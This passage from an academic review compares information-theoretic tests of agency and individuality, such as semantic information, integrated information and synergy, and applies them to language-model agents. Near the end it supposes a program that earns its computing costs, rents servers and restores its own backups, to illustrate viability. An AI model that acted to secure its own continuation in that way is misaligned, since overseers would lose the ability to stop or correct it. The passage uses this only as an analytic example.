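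*The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford, Kolchinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks of coupled oscillators also have semantic thresholds, which vary with how the network is connected. It also proposes experiments, for example with self-copying molecules in a reactor where the light keeps changing. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a talk by Maurizio Magarini on models of synthetic cells and of bacteria swimming towards food. In the bacterial models, the best survival did not require the highest mutual information, and viability was more closely related to transfer entropy. This further supports the observed version of the measure.

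*Artificial Id* (2026) does not appear to calculate semantic information, but its simulations show how easily a modeller can overestimate the need for it. Simulated bodies had to stay near moving food to persist. In the first world, selection produced a nearly constant backward push that worked without precise sensing. The experimenters then redesigned the world so that no constant push was enough. There, selected populations beat the best blind strategy in all three runs, while populations without selection did not. Comparison with a blind strategy is a cruder test than scrambling, but it would reveal the same mistake.

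### Who sets the terms

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function. Bartlett and colleagues say that it emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment rather than being imposed from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's view fits the applications better. Sowinski and colleagues used lifetime for the forager and the share of habitable land covered by flowers for the daisies. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests the work that a system expends, or its gain of a resource such as carbon. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) ties viability to a drug's effectiveness, which is the doctor's goal, not the delivery system's.

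Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a viability function is still less arbitrary than an ordinary goal, because the function has to make sense for any physical system and because an agent must usually continue to exist to achieve any other goal. They add that it may eventually be possible to derive the function from the system's dynamics, for example from the states to which the system tends to return.

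The choice of time scale matters just as much. In the food-seeking example, the information affects survival only between steps 4 and 8. No agent can starve before step 5, so scrambling causes no deaths by step 4. By step 8 the only meal has run out and practically every agent is dead, whatever its memory contained.

Whether a thermostat passes depends on the viability function. Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability, and an outdoor sensor turns a heater on when it is cold. The room is then always comfortable, so the joint entropy of the heater and room is 1 bit, which comes from whether the heater is on. If we scramble the heater's setting, it is wrong half the time, the room is often too hot or too cold, and the entropy rises to 2 bits. So with negative entropy as the viability function, the heater and room have 1 bit of semantic information. If viability means that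 the device still works next year, they have none, because a wrong setting does not break the heater.

A candle flame fails the test for the same reason as a hurricane: it would burn equally well on another candle. A flame moving along a fuse can pass if the burnt side is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, because its next position then depends on where the fuel is. Scrambling this response would send the flame onto the burnt side half the time, where it would go out. So a flame can count as using information even under the observed version, although it has no sensor and just burns whatever is next to it.

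### Searching for agents

The measure described so far can only be applied once the boundary between system and environment has been chosen. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest finding agents by trying different boundaries, time scales and starting distributions, and keeping the combinations that give the most semantic information. They propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. They leave open whether to maximise this amount, the value ΔV or the thermodynamic multiplier, and have not carried out the search.

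Such a search would avoid one problem with A*, which is that it never falls when the system grows. The universe as a whole has no environment, so its semantic information is zero. But a system made up of a cat and an independent coin on a shelf gets the same score as the cat alone, because scrambling has no effect on the coin. The search would still need a rule for preferring the cat alone.

Choosing the starting distribution in this way is riskier because it would favour distributions in which passive objects seem to have information, such as granite at wet sites and salt at dry ones. Parts of organisms could also score highly. A heart that responds to the body's need for oxygen has information that its own survival depends on, so the search might select the heart instead of the animal.

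The search would also take a long time, because each possible division requires testing every grouping of the environment's states. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways and ten in 115,975. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also assume that the division stays fixed over time, so their method can follow a flame only if its position is one of the system's variables. They mention growing systems as a topic for later work.

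### Whether an agent must make its own parts

The forager's body never wears out. Food refills its tank, and the forager dies when the fuel reaches zero because the programmers wrote that rule. But a cell has to keep rebuilding the enzymes and membranes that let it use food. Researchers in the autopoiesis tradition think this difference is essential to agency.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that returning to a preferred state is too weak a condition, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. These systems differ in where the standard of success comes from. A user or designer gives a thermostat its purpose, whereas a cell's processes make products that maintain the system in which those processes can continue. This is a good answer to the question of who chooses the viability function, because if a system's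 processes stop unless they rebuild what they depend on, whether it fails does not depend on an observer's choice.

But making one's own parts and using information to survive are separate abilities. A robot that finds its charger but cannot repair itself still uses information to keep running, and it is not obvious why it shouldn't count as an agent. Conversely, a membrane might repair itself by chemistry alone, without responding to anything but the damage. Self-production seems a better requirement for life than for agency. Kolchinsky and Wolpert claim only that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life, and perhaps not sufficient. They also suggest scrambling the information that a system's parts have about one another, which could show how much self-maintenance depends on internal signals.

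López-Díaz and Gershenson treat self-production as a basis for agency but not sufficient for it. In their account, an autonomous system regenerates the structures that direct its own processes while matter and energy flow through it. To be an agent, it must also anticipate, which means adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings based on possible futures.

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose judging a system by a profile of six signatures instead of a single score. One is semantic closure, in which symbols help to build the machinery that interprets them, as genes encode the proteins that read genes. Another is anticipatory modulation, in which the system adjusts to possible futures. The other four are the relation between measurement and control, the ability to create new possibilities for action, the open-endedness of the system's symbols, and the learning of skills that are corrected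 by their effect on viability. A profile can show that a system has some of these abilities and lacks others, but it doesn't provide an overall judgement when they conflict. López-Díaz and Gershenson call the profile provisional and describe their theory as a research programme. By comparison, semantic information has already been calculated for the food-seeking agent, and a threshold has been estimated for the forager.

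### Closure without self-production

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, also define a system by a closed loop, but they do not require the system to produce or maintain itself. They want to identify systems whose actions have internal causes. In their terms, a causal relation connects a cause to its effect through a mechanism. A constitutive relation connects a mechanism to its parts, such as a clock to its gears and hands, so any change in the mechanism is also a change in its parts.

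Their simplest system has four relations:

b := F(a)

c₀ := G(b)

c₁ := H(b)

F consists of c₀ and c₁.

For example, a bacterium's receptors (F) might turn an outside chemical (a) into an internal signal (b), which then changes both the number of receptors (c₀) and their sensitivity (c₁). Since these two make up the receptor mechanism, the signal has changed the mechanism that produced it. The boundary encloses everything in the two loops but not the chemical, which still affects what happens inside.

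Ohmura and colleagues require at least two parts because of an argument from the philosophy of mind. If F consisted of c₀ alone, every change in F would be a change in c₀, so F could not separately cause changes in c₀. They also exclude loops made only of causes, because these have no identifiable starting point. Neither restriction seems necessary once we distinguish earlier states from later ones. A mechanism can act now and change its only part a moment later, just as one animat element can affect another and receive a signal back at the next step.

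The ban on purely causal loops excludes the stored bit, but it also appears to exclude every recurrent animat, because an animat's rules never change during its life. A self-tuning controller that adjusts two of its own settings would qualify, even if its survival didn't depend on how well it worked. Ohmura and colleagues accept that their framework concerns self-determination, not self-maintenance. They leave applying it to biological and cognitive systems to future studies.

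## Computers and language-model agents

With software, the first problem is choosing which system to test. This is rarely in doubt for a self-tuning controller, which usually comes in one box. A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, whose results are also added to the text.

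There are at least five candidates for the individual in a language-model system. The chip is a physical object with a clear edge, but it usually works on many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different chips. The weights are identical in every copy of the model. A running conversation has its own history. The model together with its tools and memory files can carry information from one conversation to the next. Several copies of a model can also work as a group by exchanging messages.

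None of these behaves quite like an organism. For example, anyone can save a conversation and continue it twice. Under Doubrovinski's theory of lineages, this would count as an individual dividing, because a change made before the copying reaches both continuations, while a later change reaches only one. But when a conversation becomes too long for the model, the software often replaces the early part with a summary that loses most of the detail, so the lineage may break even if the user notices nothing.

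### A conversation in bits

No one seems to have published autonomy scores for a conversation with a language model, so this analysis works directly from the definitions. Let S be the text so far, and let E be the user and tools, including whatever they are about to send. At each turn, a message arrives from E, the model replies, and adding both to S gives S'.

Suppose each message contains 100 bits that are independent of the earlier text, and each reply adds 50 more because the program picks tokens partly at random. After ten turns the text has an entropy of 1,500 bits. The text after the next turn includes all of it, so self-prediction (A*) is also 1,500 bits. Non-closure (nC), the information the user and tools add, is 100 bits. The 50 random bits in the next reply count towards neither measure, because neither S nor E predicts them.

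If we replace the model with a program that ignores the conversation and appends 50 random bits at every turn, A* is still 1,500 bits and nC is still 100. A* measures how much text the system keeps, regardless of how the model uses that text, and it rises until the software starts to discard text.

Conditional autonomy (A) is 1,500 bits if the user's side keeps no copy of the conversation. If the user's device stores all of it, A is zero, because E already contains everything in S. In many services, the server keeps no text between turns, and the user's device sends the whole conversation with each new message. Editing the server's copy after a reply would not affect the next turn, because the next turn uses the copy from the user's device. The server's copy is therefore like the matched copier, whose state predicts its future without causing it.

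The weights contribute nothing to any of these scores because they are the same in every run and so have zero entropy. They contribute only if we average over different models. With eight equally likely models, they would add at most three bits to A*, just as a stone scores higher if we consider all the places it might have been. But changing the weights can change every reply, so the scores omit most of what distinguishes a language model from a log file.

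One way to concentrate on the model is to leave out the retained text and measure

I(reply; earlier text | latest message).

Suppose a user begins by requesting replies in one of two languages, French or German, with equal probability, and later asks a question in English. The earlier text then provides one bit of information about the reply that the question does not. The program that appends random bits scores zero. Researchers could estimate this quantity by swapping in the earlier parts of other conversations and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the same reply. But a telephone menu that stores the caller's language would also score one bit, so a positive result would show only that the system uses its memory.

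Enlarging the system to include memory files raises A* by the amount of information in those files that isn't already in the text. Adding any other file on the disk has the same effect, so we can't use A* to determine which files belong to the agent. The change in nC is more useful, because reading the agent's own notes no longer brings in information from outside the system, while a web search still does.

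A Markov blanket is easy to find for a language model. If its internal states are the numbers it calculates while processing the text, the text is the blanket, as it is for a spelling checker. The text and the model's weights determine those numbers, apart from small rounding differences, so knowing more about the user adds almost no information about them.

### Why a computer breaks into fragments

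Integrated information theory assesses a computer by the physical causes and effects among its components, not by the program it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 critique, points out that the theory specifies how to divide up the world as well as how much consciousness each part has. The dispute over conscious machines is therefore also about where their boundaries are.

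*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) gives the main worked example, which compares a small target system with a basic computer that simulates it exactly. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The target has four binary units. The computer has 117, including registers that hold the simulated state, others that hold the target's rules, a multiplexer that looks up the next state, and a clock. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target, but both go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

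The four target units form a single complex. The computer as a whole has zero system integrated information (φₛ) and breaks into 24 small complexes. Another quantity, Φ, adds up the irreducible causes and effects within a complex and the relations between them. The target has a high Φ for its size, while each of the computer's complexes has a Φ of at most 6.

The researchers then programmed the computer to simulate a different four-unit system. The new system's causal structure was very different from the first, but the computer's own causal structure hardly changed. Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of the same design would fragment too, whatever it simulated. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) draws the same conclusion about ordinary computers, but adds that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious in the same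 sense.

In response to this result, the philosopher David Chalmers asked why the theory, which considers larger units as well as individual gates, can't treat each register as one unit and find the simulated system there. Setting one register by hand changes what the others contain eight updates later, exactly as the target's rules require. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) answers that integrated information is low at every level of description, because shared components such as a processor carry all the influence between the simulated units. Marshall and colleagues add that a larger unit must itself have irreducible causal power, and that the units in the computer that meet this condition do not correspond to the simulated ones.

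The disagreement is about whether a pattern of cause and effect counts if it passes through shared machinery. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defends a view on which it might. Kanai and Ma agree that matching inputs and outputs is not enough, since a lookup table could do that. A system must also respond in the right way when someone changes its internal states, and those states must be real divisions in the machine rather than labels chosen by an observer. They conclude that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, a simulation that has it is conscious too. They do not claim that present computers meet these requirements. The registers seem to meet at least some of them, because interventions on them have the right effects.

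A very simple circuit shows how little the theory's verdict has to do with what a machine can do. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, considers a ring of N units, each of which takes the exclusive-or of itself and its next two neighbours. If N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, the whole ring is a complex in every state. The second condition ensures that each state has exactly one predecessor, which avoids the problem that reduced the XOR grid's φₛ almost to zero. When every unit is 1, Mayeux proves that

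Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ · 2⁻ᴺ / (2N) − 1.

For 20 units, this is about 27 million. The computer could simulate the ring step by step, but would still consist of small fragments.

No one appears to have calculated the complexes of a chip that runs a language model. Such chips do many operations in parallel, so the findings from the 117-unit example may not apply to them. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness* leaves open whether neuromorphic chips, which imitate the distributed wiring of brains, would form one large complex. It proposes testing approximate calculations on small networks first, because these chips lack the bottlenecks that made the simple computer easy to analyse.

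The theory may be right that an ordinary computer is not one physical whole, but this doesn't help much in finding agents. Loading different software can turn a calculator into a system that plans and acts, while the borders stay nearly the same.

### Synergy in groups of agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether a group of language-model agents can be more than a collection of individuals. In each group, ten copies of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or see one another's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents respond the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to behave differently from one another.

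Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also assigned each agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of his measures takes the group's error V, the difference between the total and the target, and compares how well it predicts itself with how well the individual guesses X₁ to X₁₀ predict it:

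I(V;V') − Σ I(Xₖ;V').

A positive score means that the present error gives more information about the next error than the sum of what each guess gives separately. The score can be positive even without any interaction. For example, if V is the majority value of three independent stored bits, V never changes, so it gives one bit of information about its next value. Each stored bit gives 0.19 bit about that value, so the score is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 bit.

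The controls are therefore essential. Riedl compared the real records with shuffled ones. Some shuffles swapped guesses between agents to remove their stable identities. Others shifted each agent's record in time, which preserves the individual patterns but disrupts their alignment. A time shift would show that the three stored bits' score doesn't depend on alignment, since it leaves their records and score unchanged. Riedl also checked the results against a baseline with no synergy between agents.

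Only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a significant score on this measure individually, no more than chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent level. But a joint test combining the groups was highly significant for every prompt (p < 10⁻¹⁶), which suggests many weak effects in the same direction. A second measure, the synergy between pairs of agents in predicting their joint next guesses, was also above its control level for all three prompts.

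Riedl measured how much information three agents' current guesses together give about the group's next error. The corrected value was around zero with the first two prompts but clearly positive with the third (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). With the third prompt, the agents also settled into more distinct roles. Riedl describes this as a change from a collection of individuals to a collective.

That description is stronger than the results support. Under the third prompt, three agents predicted the group's error about as well as the best two of them, so the stability came from alignment between pairs rather than a structure that needed all three. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl does not claim that the groups outperform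 a single agent, and he notes that systems without sophisticated cognition can have synergy too.

Under integrated information theory, we would reach a different conclusion about the same groups. The agents influence one another only through a program that gives them feedback on their total. If we leave this program out of the candidate set and hold its state fixed, no agent affects any other, so φₛ is zero. Only a set that includes the program could be a complex.

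The results were broadly similar for Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop the total from swinging back and forth. Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning about how to reconcile its own strategy with the group's feedback. These models are now old and were tested on only one task, so the findings may not apply to current agents that exchange detailed messages.

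### Synergy within a model and between people and models

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) extend the approach to other candidate systems. They describe a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues of attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the strength of each head's output at every token and measured synergy between pairs of heads. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated in the early and late ones. Untrained models did not show this pattern. Disabling the synergistic heads reduced performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did, so the measure identified something that affects behaviour, although it did not identify a border around the synergistic heads.

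Riedl and Rosas also treat a person and an AI model as one system. In an earlier study by Riedl and Weidmann, people with access to a model did better than they did alone, even on questions that the model could not answer by itself. Riedl and Rosas argue that the model provides no unique information about the outcome in these cases, so its contribution must be mostly synergy.

This argument depends on what counts as the model's contribution. If the variable records only whether the model can answer the question alone, it has the same value for all of these questions, so it cannot contribute synergy either. If it records the model's messages, some of them might be useful by themselves, because a wrong answer can still contain a helpful step. Riedl and Rosas mention that the earlier study also estimated the synergy directly and found it positive, which is better evidence.

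They acknowledge that the theory does not specify which parts, target, timescale or measure of redundancy to use. For a language model, the parts could be single artificial neurons, attention heads or whole layers. The method can show whether the chosen parts work together, but not which parts belong to one individual.

### Changing the consequences of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts with agency instead of a boundary. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt how they choose actions if those actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

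Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times out of ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses three times out of four and otherwise slips to the opposite one. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Now suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Going left now succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes it slip three times out of four.

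The experimenter here changes a rule that holds across many trials, rather than moving the mouse or the cheese once. Kenton and colleagues call the variables that describe such rules mechanism variables. Their first algorithm changes each mechanism variable in turn and records which others respond. The second uses these responses to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. Someone who has listed the variables can therefore use the algorithms to find the agents among them.

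A thermostat by itself fails the test. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The training process is an agent, but the learned policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts once training ends.

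A language-model agent complicates this, because it can adapt while its weights stay fixed. Suppose an agent has to deliver a report to a colleague. One of its two commands sends files to the colleague, and the other sends them to an archive. If the experimenter swaps their effects and updates the documentation, a capable agent will use the other command. It might also discover the swap by checking where its first file went. A fixed script would keep using the original command without discovering the swap.

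Whether this counts as adapting depends on how we describe the agent's way of choosing. Its habit of using a particular command for this task has changed, but the complete rule that maps every possible text to an action has not, because the new documentation is just a different input to that rule. Judging by the habit seems fairer, because if we judged by the complete rule, a person who reads the same documentation might not count as adapting either. But judging by the habit means that the agent is the running conversation rather than the weights.

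Software is well suited to this kind of test because an experimenter can save a conversation, restart it from exactly the same point and change only what a command does. A good control would be an equally noticeable change with no effect on the goal, such as swapping two commands that both send files to the archive. If the agent changes its choice just as often in the control, it is probably reacting to the wording and not to the consequences. Experiments like this appear feasible on current agents, although co-author Tom Everitt wrote in a comment on zac_kenton's Alignment Forum post about the work that the work's main value is conceptual clarification and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant.

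The test does not require the agent to keep itself in existence. An agent may adapt perfectly to deliver a report but have no way of affecting whether it runs tomorrow.

### What viability could mean for software

Calculating semantic information requires a viability function, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's standard choice is negative entropy. By this measure, the text in the earlier example would, oddly, become less viable as the conversation went on, because it gains 150 bits of entropy at every turn.

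We could instead count a program as viable while it is running, but people can stop a program and resume it later without damage. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* quotes Derek Shiller's question about what would happen to an experience if someone paused the computation halfway through for a thousand years. The same question arises for viability, because the program is inactive for almost all of that time by the clock but uninterrupted if we count computing steps. The timescale is less arbitrary for an animal, because its chemistry does not allow such a pause under ordinary conditions.

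How much semantic information an agent has also depends on who pays for its computer. Suppose an agent must earn the cost of its computing time. Only one of its two clients pays, each is equally likely to be that client, and a memory file records which one it is. With the correct file, the agent always earns enough to continue. If we scramble the files among many such agents, half of them work for the wrong client and have to shut down. The file therefore provides one bit of semantic information. If the operator covers the computing costs regardless, the same file provides none, because scrambling it doesn't affect whether the agent keeps running.

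In this example the operator decides that an agent without money must stop, so the standard of success still comes from outside, as it does for a thermostat. But López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the source of that standard as one consideration among several, not as a test that separates all organisms from all possible machines. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) takes the stricter view that the relevant kind of causal power needs a physical substrate that sustains it against decay.

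A program that rented its own servers and restored its own backups would be harder to dismiss as an ordinary artefact, because its continued operation would depend partly on what it did. An observer could scramble the program's information about where its backups were to measure how much it relied on that information. The observer would still have to decide whether a restored copy is the same system and whether one surviving copy is enough for the system to count as surviving.

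### Which criteria can be calculated

Of the criteria discussed so far, published calculations on actual language models seem to cover only synergy. Most of the others are well defined, but they differ greatly in what they would require:

| Criterion | Status for language-model systems | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket | follows from the design if only text goes in and out | a choice of internal states |
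| A*, A and nC | could be estimated | many comparable conversations |
| Information flow | could be estimated | edited texts and repeated runs |
| Causal blanket | could be approximated | grouping histories by what they predict |
| Complete local integration | defined, but not feasible at this scale | probabilities for every pattern and its parts |
| Lineage | defined, but only rough estimates are possible | bounds on program length |
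| Complexes | calculated for a 117-unit computer, not for a modern chip | a causal model of the hardware and a search through its parts |
| Synergy | calculated for attention heads and groups of agents | a choice of parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure |
| Causal test of agency | could be carried out | a list of possible decisions and outcomes |
| Semantic information | lacks an agreed definition of viability | a rule for when the software has ceased to exist |
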